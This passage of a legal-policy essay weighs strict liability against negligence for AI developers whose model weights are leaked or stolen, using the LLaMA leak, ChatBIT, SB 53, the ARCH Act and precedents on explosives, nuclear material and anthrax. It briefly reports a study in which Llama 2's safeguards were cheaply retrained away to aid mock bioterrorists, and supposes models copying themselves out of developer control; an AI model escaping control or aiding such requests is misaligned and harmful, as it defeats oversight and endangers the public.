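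The senators objected mostly to Meta's choice of recipients and the terms on which it shared LLaMA. If burglars had stolen the model from a locked server, the senators would have had to fault Meta's security instead. They also knew little about what Meta had done. The press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), describes the company's vetting of researchers as apparently minimal, but in the letter it announces, the senators were still asking how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria.

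The senators wanted answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram", by which he meant a threat that warned off open-source developers without imposing a rule. Meta published Llama 2 a month later, which suggests that the letter did not deter it much.

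### Predicted harm and recorded harm

Many people expected the leak to lead to widespread abuse. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in The Verge, told his followers to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody fully knew what such models could do, each one in wide circulation was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. The senators also warned of fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy.

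The senators could cite only uses much milder than cybercrime. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA, but took it down soon after release, partly because it gave false and troubling answers.

Alpaca may not have been a result of the leak. Meta was approving applications from academics like the Stanford team that built it, so the team could well have had a lawful copy and built the same chatbot without the leak.

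A clearer case of abuse was reported in late June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* records a Washington Post story about "Allie", a chatbot based on LLaMA that took part in sexual role-play, allegedly including rape and abuse. Llama 2 did not exist yet, so Allie's creator very probably used the leaked weights, either directly or through a model someone else had built from them. The entry lists Meta as the developer, individual LLaMA users as the deployers, and the general public as the party harmed. It also calls LLaMA "open-source" and does not mention the leak, so a reader who knew the case only from this entry would think Meta had released the model to the public on purpose.

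This is a small example of how a harm can be listed under a developer's name regardless of how others got the weights. The entry contains no claim that Meta was at fault, and it lists the main cause as human and intentional. But anyone counting the incidents listed under each developer would count this one against Meta.

None of these accounts records a death, a physical injury or a large financial loss. This is weak evidence about small harms, because a fraudster who runs LLaMA at home leaves no logs with Meta, and the victim of a scam email cannot tell which model wrote it. It is better evidence about large harms, since investigators would have looked hard at the tools behind a mass killing or a billion-dollar attack. There was also reason to expect less abuse than Ladish did. Vipul Ved Prakash told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He had an interest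 in the matter, because his company was leading a project to build open models on a replica of LLaMA's training data, but he had also helped to build a widely used anti-spam system.

Harms after July 2023 are harder to attribute to the leak, because anyone could by then lawfully download a newer Meta model, and reports of misuse that mention "Llama" do not always specify the version.

### Did Chinese military researchers use the leaked copy?

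The most serious reported use raises this problem. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's models. The paper describing ChatBIT had six authors, four from two civilian universities and two from institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science.

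Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 13B, which Meta had published openly. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (July 2025) did the same. But the researchers' own paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives it as "LLaMA-13B", the name and spelling of the first version. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, likewise gives "Llama 13B".

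Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, supports both readings. He describes the 13-billion-parameter model as based on Llama 2, but also says that Meta introduced it in its February 2023 research paper, months before Llama 2 came out. I think the first LLaMA is more likely to be the base, mainly because the people who built ChatBIT said it was.

If they did use the first version, they probably had the leaked weights or something derived from them, since Meta had offered that model only to approved applicants. Their paper's abstract does not explain how they got it. One of the civilian universities might have applied successfully in 2023, but Meta seems unlikely to have knowingly approved a military institute. Meta's reply to Reuters doesn't clarify how they got the model, because Reuters asked and Meta answered as if it were an ordinary open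 one. A spokesperson called it "a single, and outdated, version of an American open-source model", and Meta's director of public policy said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

ChatBIT also probably did little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and found that it answered military questions better than Vicuna-13B, another model descended from LLaMA. Its scores, which measured how closely its wording matched reference answers, were 1.6 to 3.2 points higher. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the tool could add. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the researchers did not say whether the army had put it into service. Haver reports that the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, so any advantage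 from LLaMA probably did not last long.

ChatBIT is therefore a recorded case of people whom the US government would not have wanted to help using LLaMA in a way Meta had not allowed. No resulting injury is recorded, and ChatBIT's link to the leak is only probable.

### LLaMA under SB 53

SB 53 did not exist in 2023, but applying it to LLaMA is a useful exercise. A rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text: about two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

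6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

The California act's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, about 180 times the number used to train the largest LLaMA model. Training all four versions took less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta would therefore not have had to report to California about LLaMA, no matter what anyone did with the leaked copies.

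The leak would also not have counted as a critical safety incident, which requires a death or bodily injury. If Meta had trained LLaMA with 200 times the computing power and everything else had happened the same way, thousands of strangers would have had a frontier model on their own machines, and Meta would still not have had to report the leak. New York's original text might have required a report.

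Unlike the victim of a theft, Meta had given LLaMA to third parties before it leaked, so it would arguably have deployed the model under the act's definition. Meta might have answered that sharing the files for research and evaluation is not what people usually mean by deploying a model. If that answer failed, California could have traced the harm to Meta's decision to share the weights, which the senators criticized, without having to settle what "storage" means.

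## The case that the developer should answer however the weights got out

The senators who wrote to Meta had to argue that the company had been careless with LLaMA. Under strict liability, no one would have to show carelessness. If attackers used a copy of a model to kill people, the company that trained it would pay damages, whether a researcher had leaked the files or a foreign intelligence service had broken through excellent security.

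Supporters of this rule point out that the danger would not exist if the developer had not trained the model. The developer chose to train it, expects to profit from it and decides how well to guard the weights, while the people who die in an attack had no say in these decisions. The thief is more to blame than the developer, but suing the thief would do the victims little good. A lawsuit will not deter a terrorist group, a foreign government can ignore a judgment, and a lone criminal cannot pay one. If the developer does not pay either, the loss stays with the victims or falls on taxpayers.

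### What its supporters ask for

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) made much of this case on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group. Arnold argued that liability cannot deter people who already know they are breaking the law, whereas developers have great control over whether such people obtain a powerful model. But existing law might not hold developers liable, because courts may treat the criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation and because it is unclear what security a developer owes anyone. Victims who could sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds" would then go without compensation.

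Arnold was more tentative, saying that Congress should "consider" one of two remedies. The first was strict liability for malicious use of exfiltrated systems and openly published weights. The second was a legal duty to keep weights secure, which would be much closer to negligence. Arnold accepted that even the most careful security sometimes fails, and warned that making developers liable only for theft might push them towards publishing their weights. Congress could soften the strict rule by applying it only to the largest developers, or by letting companies apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions. If the condition were good security, the result would again be close to negligence.

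Two of Arnold's other recommendations are firmer. One would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no exception for stolen models. The other would make them strictly liable when a model copies itself out of their control.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reached a similar proposal through an experiment. They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants questioned Meta's Llama 2 and a copy that had been retrained to answer everything. The original refused almost every openly malicious request, while the retrained copy nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one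 to three hours available, though one person came very close. Every participant had both models and could search the web, so the experiment cannot show how much the models added to a search engine. It does show that someone with the weights can remove safeguards cheaply, since the retraining cost about $200, compared with millions for training the original.

Gopal and colleagues would make developers liable for catastrophic damage if they release weights or "fail to keep them secure against external or internal attackers". Their outline of the scheme lists release by an outsider as a ground for liability and does not mention fault, though the word "fail" might suggest carelessness. The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known, and lawmakers could cap the liability. Developers would also have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurance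 may be the most useful part of the plan against theft, because an insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has good reason to inspect the developer's security beforehand.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability more widely, to harm from frontier models in general. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he objected that SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have held developers liable only if they neglected certain precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so a company could follow every recognised practice and still cause a catastrophe. Victims would struggle to prove that it should have taken a precaution nobody had thought of. They would face the same problem if a spy stole the weights through a software flaw that nobody else had discovered.

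Weil's legal basis fits theft less well. He relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which, in the version he quotes, covers uncommon activities that remain highly risky "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". If all actors took reasonable care, nobody would steal a model or build a weapon with it. The doctrine is a better fit for a model that escapes by itself. Weil also says strict liability should apply at least to harm arising from "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior", which again fits escape better than theft, since a stolen model may do exactly what the thief asks.

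Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in Tech Policy Press for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, but his argument has a similar gap. He suggests that courts might hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, but after a theft, the thief may be both.

Weil also recognises that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer and any plausible insurer could pay, and that a company bankrupted by a $1 trillion disaster has no more to lose from a $10 trillion one. He would therefore add punitive damages to compensation in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that for every stolen model that causes a $1 trillion catastrophe, 100 others cause $10 million of damage each, and that a developer and its insurer can pay at most $100 billion. The catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid. Adding $9 billion in punitive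 damages to each of the 100 smaller cases would make up the difference, so developers would face the full expected cost in advance. The ratio of small cases to large ones is hard to estimate, particularly while there are no documented thefts to count.

### What the ARCH Act would do about a stolen copy

The most detailed version of the strict position is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no exception for theft. The institute's July 2026 summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, compares frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence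 when a few companies control the evidence. That would be a serious obstacle after a theft, because the developer would hold most of the records of its own security.

The bill declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. It does not list storage, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes. If thieves took a model before launch, the developer could argue that it had released nothing and that the danger came from storing the model.

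Victims could point out that the sentence creating the liability does not require a release, and that the attackers could not have used the model if the developer had not trained it. The bill also adds up deaths over a year from all models "developed or controlled" by one company, which suggests that a model can count after the company has lost control of it. The bill therefore probably covers stolen copies, but the drafters could remove most of the doubt by adding the word "storage".

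A second possible defence comes from the bill's definition of the "chain of development", the series of frontier developers who share liability for a model. The definition excludes anyone whose contribution was so remote in time or function that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause (one connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability). The developer would point out that a theft and a mass murder came between its work and the deaths, which is much the same as arguing that they were a superseding cause. The defence would probably fail if the attackers relied on abilities that the developer had trained into the model, since the exclusion applies only if no reasonable factfinder could side with the victims. It would be stronger if the copy was ten years old and several other groups had retrained it.

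Under the bill, the chain also includes the developer of any model that another was distilled from, even if the distillation was unauthorised. An American company could thus share liability for a Chinese competitor's model if the competitor had secretly trained it on the American model's answers. This is harder to justify than liability for a stolen copy, since the competitor made the weights itself.

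The thief would usually owe nothing under the ARCH Act. Only frontier developers in the chain can be liable, and the bill proposes the same computing threshold as SB 53, which a criminal gang running a stolen copy would not meet. A rival AI company that stole the weights and retrained them could be in the chain. The bill leaves other law intact, so victims could still sue the gang and prosecutors could charge its members. But a developer that had paid the victims could use the act only to seek contributions from other developers, and would need another law to recover money from the thieves.

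The threshold for catastrophic harm is high: at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The hypothetical attack that killed 60 people would not qualify on its death toll alone, so the families might still have to prove negligence. But the bill adds up property damage over 12 months, so it would count the hypothetical attacks on 40 hospitals together, even if each fell short of SB 53's threshold.

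### Stolen nuclear material

International law already holds nuclear operators liable for harm done with material stolen from them. Under the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), the operator of a nuclear installation, which can be a storage site, has "absolute" liability for nuclear damage. The operator generally remains liable for material that came from its site until another authorised operator takes charge of it, so theft does not transfer the liability. The exceptions cover war, insurrection and, usually, exceptional natural disasters, but not theft.

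The convention's time limits confirm this reading. Victims normally have ten years from a nuclear incident to bring a claim, but if the material was stolen, they must also sue within 20 years of the theft. If thieves took material in 2000 and it caused damage in 2015, the victims would have to sue by 2020. This second limit would be unnecessary if a theft ended the operator's liability.

*Catastrophic Liability* describes nuclear operators as remaining liable for harm by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security. The convention is stricter, because it makes operators liable even when their security is faultless. It is therefore a better precedent for the strict position than the paper suggests.

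A 1997 revision removed the special time limit for stolen nuclear material. The amended text, IAEA's *1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), allows claims for death or injury up to 30 years after the incident and claims for other damage up to ten years after it, regardless of when the theft took place. Only a minority of the original convention's members have adopted the revision.

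The 1963 convention gives nuclear operators some protection in return for this liability. It lets a country cap the liability at as little as $5 million per incident, in dollars tied to the 1963 price of gold. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and if that falls short, the government covers the rest up to the cap. Victims generally cannot sue anyone except the operator, but the operator can recover its payments from a person who caused the damage on purpose. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains in its commentary that legislators wanted to compensate victims promptly without placing "excessive burdens" on a young industry.

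The precedent therefore supports strict liability when it is concentrated on a few companies and combined with compulsory insurance and a cap on compensation. Gopal and colleagues come closest to proposing all of this, though they make the cap optional. The ARCH Act is as strict as the convention and also concentrates liability on a few companies, but it does not require insurance or limit compensation.

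Someone who steals weights can make any number of copies, and the original stays on the developer's server, whereas a theft of uranium removes a fixed quantity from the operator's stock. A developer that was strictly liable for harm done with every copy would face a much larger and less predictable bill than a nuclear operator that had lost one batch of fuel. This makes a cap on liability, or a time limit that runs from the theft, more important for AI than for nuclear power.

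### The explosion outside Anchorage

American courts have also held a company strictly liable after criminals misused its dangerous property. On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage building north of Anchorage, Alaska, and damaged buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two earlier. Property owners' insurers and others sued du Pont, which leased the storage building, and Yukon Equipment, which ran it.

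The state's supreme court ruled against both companies. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co*, Matthews (1978) wrote for the court that anyone who stores explosives is liable for the damage the explosives do, even if the site is remote and the owner is careful. The owner creates the risk for its own business, while the neighbours' only connection with that business is the damage to their property. The same argument applies to AI developers with little change.

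The companies also argued that the men's crime was a superseding cause. Matthews accepted that this defence could apply under strict liability, but found it failed on the facts. Burglars had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before, usually to steal explosives, and it was not "highly extraordinary" for thieves to destroy a building to hide their crime. He added that if victims had to show that the exact details of the crime were foreseeable, strict liability would lose its point.

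A developer's lawyers could point to a large difference between that case and stolen weights. The explosives went off where the companies kept them, and Matthews stressed that the risk of an explosion at the storage site was what made storing them dangerous. The court did not decide what would have happened if the men had used the explosives they took earlier to blow up a bank in another town. Harm from stolen weights will nearly always resemble the bank bombing, because the thief runs the copy somewhere else. But the main danger of storing weights is that someone will steal and use them, so a bioweapon attack with a stolen copy is arguably the kind of harm that makes storing them dangerous.

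The court could also rely on more than a century of decisions about explosives. Matthews suggested that a more unusual hazard might call for a six-part test of the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location is suitable, and the activity's value to the community. The severity of the possible harm and the small number of frontier developers would favour strict liability for storing frontier weights, while the lack of any documented theft and the value of AI to the public would weigh against it. Matthews noted that even for explosives, some states impose strict liability for storage only if the site was badly chosen.

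Other precedents favour the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous items rather than use them. He quotes a 2013 North Carolina decision that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not automatically create liability when someone else takes it and uses it illegally. The Alaska case does not settle whether a model's weights are more like a magazine of explosives or a gun in a cupboard. A court would have to decide that, or a legislature could settle it by statute.

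### The benefits that developers give to others

Ramakrishnan also doubts that a legislature should do so. His main objection is that a developer under general strict liability would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. If a model helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, the patient may gain years of life while the developer earns a small fee. A company may therefore withhold products that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably kept some vaccines off the market in this way. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one beginner becomes a successful hacker and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He argues that holding the developer liable for this would be implausible.

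Weil answers that building frontier AI should still be profitable if it creates more value than harm. This assumes that developers can collect most of the value, which Ramakrishnan denies. In a later article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil suggests that governments pay developers for the benefits they can't collect on, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Even a generously subsidised company would want its model to refuse a useful request if answering could lead to a lawsuit.

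This objection is much weaker for theft than for release. Ramakrishnan's examples concern what developers let the public do, and the public gains little or nothing when a criminal steals a model. If the fear of liability leads a company to guard its weights better, the model can still answer the doctor's questions. Courts can apply different rules to theft and deliberate release while taking both risks equally seriously, as Ramakrishnan insists they should.

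The objection still partly holds, because reasonable security would not stop every theft. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the harm done through thefts that such security would have missed, while under strict liability it owes damages for all of it. Since it cannot prevent those thefts at a sensible cost, its main way to reduce what it owes is to have less worth stealing. It might leave biology out of a model's training, which would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Meta gave universities copies of LLaMA's weights, and a developer facing strict liability might decline to do the same, or might not train the model at all.

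How much this matters depends on what the model can do. If a thief could do nothing worse with it than write convincing spam, strict liability might discourage useful work and prevent little harm. If it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the public might be better off if the developer waited until it could protect the weights. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line between ordinary and abnormally dangerous abilities without making the same judgements as in a negligence case. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the harm done, so a court would mostly count deaths and damage. But the developer has to decide what to train and how to guard it before anyone knows what harm a thief will do.

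## The case that the developer should answer only for careless security

In a negligence suit, a court would ask only whether the developer took reasonable care when it decided how to secure the weights. American courts would most likely apply this rule today. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful.

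Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that poorly protects a stored model from its own staff. A staff member steals the model and uses one of its dangerous abilities to kill many people. The victims could not rely on product liability, since the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence does not require a sale or distribution. It rests on a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, which can include taking care not to give a criminal the means to cause it.

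Ramakrishnan finds the same gap in product liability in two other cases. In one, a foreign adversary intercepts weights being sent to a government agency for classified testing. In the other, a developer lends a copy of the model to an outside tester it hasn't properly vetted, and a malicious insider there steals the model. The tester case resembles the LLaMA leak, since the complaint would be about whom the developer trusted.

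To win, the victims' families would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach led to the deaths, that the link was close enough for the law to recognise despite the thief's crime, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates.

### Duty: the anthrax letters

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) notes that defendants seldom dispute that they owed a duty. They are more likely to dispute it when someone else did the harm, because people ordinarily have no duty to stop a third party from hurting a stranger. The most useful precedent for people harmed with a stolen model is a Florida case about stolen anthrax.

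In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to addresses in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Boca Raton, Florida, inhaled the spores and was the first of five people to die. His widow, Maureen, sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the strain came from the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that the government had not provided adequate security even though samples had been missing there as early as 1992. Her claims against Battelle included failing to check the backgrounds of people it hired to work with anthrax.

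The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal. A federal appeals court could not find a clear answer in Florida law, so it asked the state's highest court whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous materials" owes the general public reasonable care to prevent their unauthorised interception and spread. It also asked whether, if not, the duty arises once such materials have a history of going missing.

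In the Supreme Court of Florida's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), four of the five participating justices answered yes to the first part. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act with reasonable care, and greater risks require more care. The justices rejected the idea that the laboratories had merely failed to protect Stevens from someone else, because the laboratories had created a new danger by choosing to work with anthrax, and the public had virtually no way to protect itself once it was loose.

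The court answered yes to the first question, so it did not need to decide whether earlier losses would create a duty. That helps victims of a stolen model, since there is no documented theft of weights they could cite as an earlier loss. But the majority also adopted a passage by the trial judge, Daniel Hurley, that relied partly on the missing samples, so a developer that had never lost anything would have a somewhat better defence than Fort Detrick.

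The dissenting justice, Charles Wells, wanted to apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities instead. He thought it protected only people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed, not the public at large, and he would have answered the question no. A stricter rule can therefore leave some victims worse off if courts limit who may use it.

The decision allowed Maureen Stevens to sue but did not establish that anyone had been careless. The court assumed that her allegations were true and left open whether the laboratories' conduct was closely enough connected to her husband's death. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to Judge Hurley in *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009). He was about to either dismiss the suit or send it towards trial when the government settled in late 2011. It agreed to pay the family $2.5 million while denying negligence,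 according to PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*. PBS's *$50 Million Anthrax Lawsuit Settled* (2011) reported that the family had originally sought $50 million.

A developer would object that anthrax is dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas most people use a frontier model for harmless tasks such as writing emails. How far the precedent applies therefore depends on what the stolen model can do. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the developer would find it hard to reject the comparison with a laboratory.

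### Duty: the stolen vehicles of California

Courts in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, have dealt with a similar question about stolen cars. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman had left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in it, and a thief took it and collided with a motorcyclist. The Supreme Court of California held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty to keep the car from thieves. The court said she had no reason to think a thief would drive badly, and that she could have lent the car without being negligent, even though a borrower was sure to drive it and bad driving would therefore have been more likely. A developer might make the same argument if other companies had lawfully published weights as capable as the stolen ones.

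The court distinguished that case in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955). Building contractors had left a 26-ton bulldozer on top of a mesa in San Diego without an effective lock. Young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and pointed it at a canyon. It rolled down the hill, crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the people inside. The court said the owners did have a duty to guard against meddlers, because an uncontrolled bulldozer was extremely dangerous and people were known to climb on the machines. A simple lock would have removed the risk. The ruling gave the victims a new trial rather than damages.

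In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), by contrast, the Supreme Court of California ordered judgment for a father and son injured in a crash involving a stolen truck. Roofers had left the two-ton truck unlocked overnight in a rough part of Redding, with the key in the ignition, and an unidentified thief drove it head-on into another vehicle. The court said an owner may have a duty in "special circumstances", such as a greater foreseeable risk, a more serious possible injury or a lighter burden of prevention.

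The outcome of later cases has depended on how easily the thief got the vehicle. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners, Inc.* (1984), a former employee took a truck from his old company's open lot in a high-crime area. The Supreme Court of California held that the company could not win without a trial because the two sides disagreed about whether it had left the truck unlocked with the keys inside. But in *Kiick v. Levias* (1980), the California Court of Appeal held that a general rise in car theft was not a special circumstance.

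The owner also won in *Murphy v. Pina* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case. A man took a rental car's key from a rack in his grandmother's body shop and crashed the car 13 days later, injuring his passenger. The shop kept its keys behind the reception counter, out of customers' sight, and had never had a vehicle stolen. The court held that neither the grandmother nor her business had a duty to protect the passenger.

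Frontier weights fit the first two special circumstances well, because a stolen copy could do more harm than any truck and skilled thieves have good reason to want one. The burden of prevention is harder to judge, because the bulldozer's owners needed only a proper lock, while keeping out a foreign intelligence service might be very expensive for a developer. The victims would have their best case if the thief got in because the company had neglected an inexpensive precaution, such as removing a former employee's access. A developer with sensible precautions and no earlier thefts could cite *Murphy* and hope to end the case before it reached a jury.

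### Breach: how victims might show carelessness

If the developer has a duty, it breaches that duty by taking less care than a reasonably prudent developer would. Choi explains that the developer would have to know the techniques a prudent one would know, but would not be expected to use cutting-edge research that few companies had put into practice.

Other companies' practices are strong evidence of whether a developer was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a sign of negligence. A 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation, applied this to the theft of weights. Its key findings, reprinted in *AI Liability* (barnoldlaw, 2024), list strong information security for weights among the practices developers may wish to adopt to avoid liability.

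A developer can be found negligent even if its security matches the industry's, because the whole industry may be lagging. But Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, while good practice is still changing quickly. A developer would then usually avoid liability if it guarded its weights as well as its reputable competitors did, even if none of them could stop a capable spy. Customary care would make sense for disputed training methods, but it is less convincing for security, because banks and laboratories have long experience of guarding things that people want to steal.

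A company's own rules can also count against it. In the bulldozer case, one of the owners testified that the machines were supposed to be locked and that he had feared someone would get hurt if strangers climbed on them. Justice Jesse Carter, in a separate opinion, used this testimony to show that the owners had foreseen the danger. If an AI company announced that two employees must approve every transfer of weights, and an insider acting alone copied them, the victims' lawyers would show the jury the announcement.

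The victims would rely even more heavily on a large developer's failure to follow its SB 53 framework, because that failure violates the act itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The statute must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the victims would argue that SB 53 was, since it requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights. The developer would answer that the act lets it choose most of the framework's details, so it might break a very ambitious promise and still have better security than reasonable care requires.

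This creates an incentive to promise less. Ramakrishnan worries more generally that the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. An audit that finds weak security would help the company's engineers, but if the company did not fix the problems in time, the victims' lawyers could use the audit against it.

Without such documents, outsiders may know very little about how a company guarded its weights. Once they sue, they can demand records and question witnesses, which helped in the anthrax case. According to ABA Journal's *US Settles Suit with Anthrax Victim's Family for $2.5 Million*, the family's lawyer said that documents and testimony showed weak laboratory security and minimal vetting of scientists. But the suit lasted eight years, and ProPublica's *Government settles case brought by first anthrax victim for $2.5 million* reported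 that the settlement let the government keep material from public scrutiny, so the next family to sue a laboratory would have had to repeat much of the work.

Ramakrishnan would ease the problem of proof when a model itself behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime, by letting victims reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would help if a model broke out of its developer's servers, but it would do little for victims of an ordinary theft, in which a person commits the crime and the model may work exactly as its developer intended.

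### When a missing precaution is careless

No developer can take every possible precaution. A common way to decide whether it should have taken a particular precaution is to compare the cost with the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic theft, and that extra security costing $100 million a year would halve that chance.

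If the catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, the extra security would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year (0.5 percent of $10 billion). That is less than the $100 million a year the security costs, so leaving it out is not negligent. If the catastrophe would do $40 billion of harm, the extra security would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, and leaving it out is negligent. The expected harm prevented equals the cost when the catastrophe would do $20 billion of harm.

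Strict liability leads the developer to the same choices, provided that it can pay for the whole catastrophe. It would compare its expected damages with and without the extra security:

| Per year | If the harm is $10 billion | If the harm is $40 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm without the extra security | $100 million | $400 million |
| Expected harm with it | $50 million | $200 million |
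| Does the developer buy it under either rule? | No | Yes |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | Nothing | $100 million for security |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $100 million in damages | $100 million for security and $200 million in damages |

The rules differ in who bears the remaining risk. In both cases, the developer pays after a catastrophic theft under strict liability, but the victims bear the loss under negligence because the developer made the sensible choice.

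A real case would be less exact than these sums. If the yearly chance of theft were 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent, the extra security would prevent only $80 million of expected harm even in the $40 billion case, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Nobody has the record of past thefts needed to tell those two rates apart. A jury would also judge the decision after the catastrophe, when the risk is likely to seem more obvious than it did beforehand.

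### Factual cause: would better security have stopped this thief?

A careless developer should answer for harm done with its stolen model only if the theft would not have happened without the carelessness. If the company skipped background checks and a foreign intelligence service then broke in over the internet, the missing checks did not contribute to the harm. Even a relevant failure may not have mattered if the attackers could have gotten past reasonable security as well.

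Companies that keep the weights will often be able to argue plausibly that better security would not have stopped the thief, but courts have been fairly generous to victims on this question. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 case in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. A search might well have failed, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Under this approach, a developer that left its weights almost unguarded could not easily escape liability by arguing that the thief was brilliant.

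The anthrax case shows that the facts can still be hard to establish. The FBI concluded that the killer was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Yet CIDRAP's *DOJ defense of Army lab stirs up anthrax case controversy* (2011) described court papers in which the Justice Department, defending the suit, seemed to doubt that Ivins could have made the powder there. The department had to explain why its filings appeared to undercut the FBI. A developer could likewise dispute where an attacker's model came from.

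### Foreseeability: when the thief's crime is no excuse

A developer that loses on all these points would still argue that the thieves' crimes ended its responsibility. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, says in section 449 that an act does not excuse a defendant, even if it is a crime, when the likelihood of that act is one of the dangers that make the defendant's conduct negligent. People lock up a dangerous thing because someone may take it and do harm, so it would be odd if the theft excused the failure to lock it up.

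The Supreme Court of California applied this rule to the bulldozer. Deliberate meddling was one of the hazards that made it careless to leave the machine unlocked, so the young men's misconduct was not a superseding cause. But the rule does not create a duty. The owner of the stolen car in *Richards* owed the motorcyclist no duty, so the court did not need to decide whether the thief's conduct excused her.

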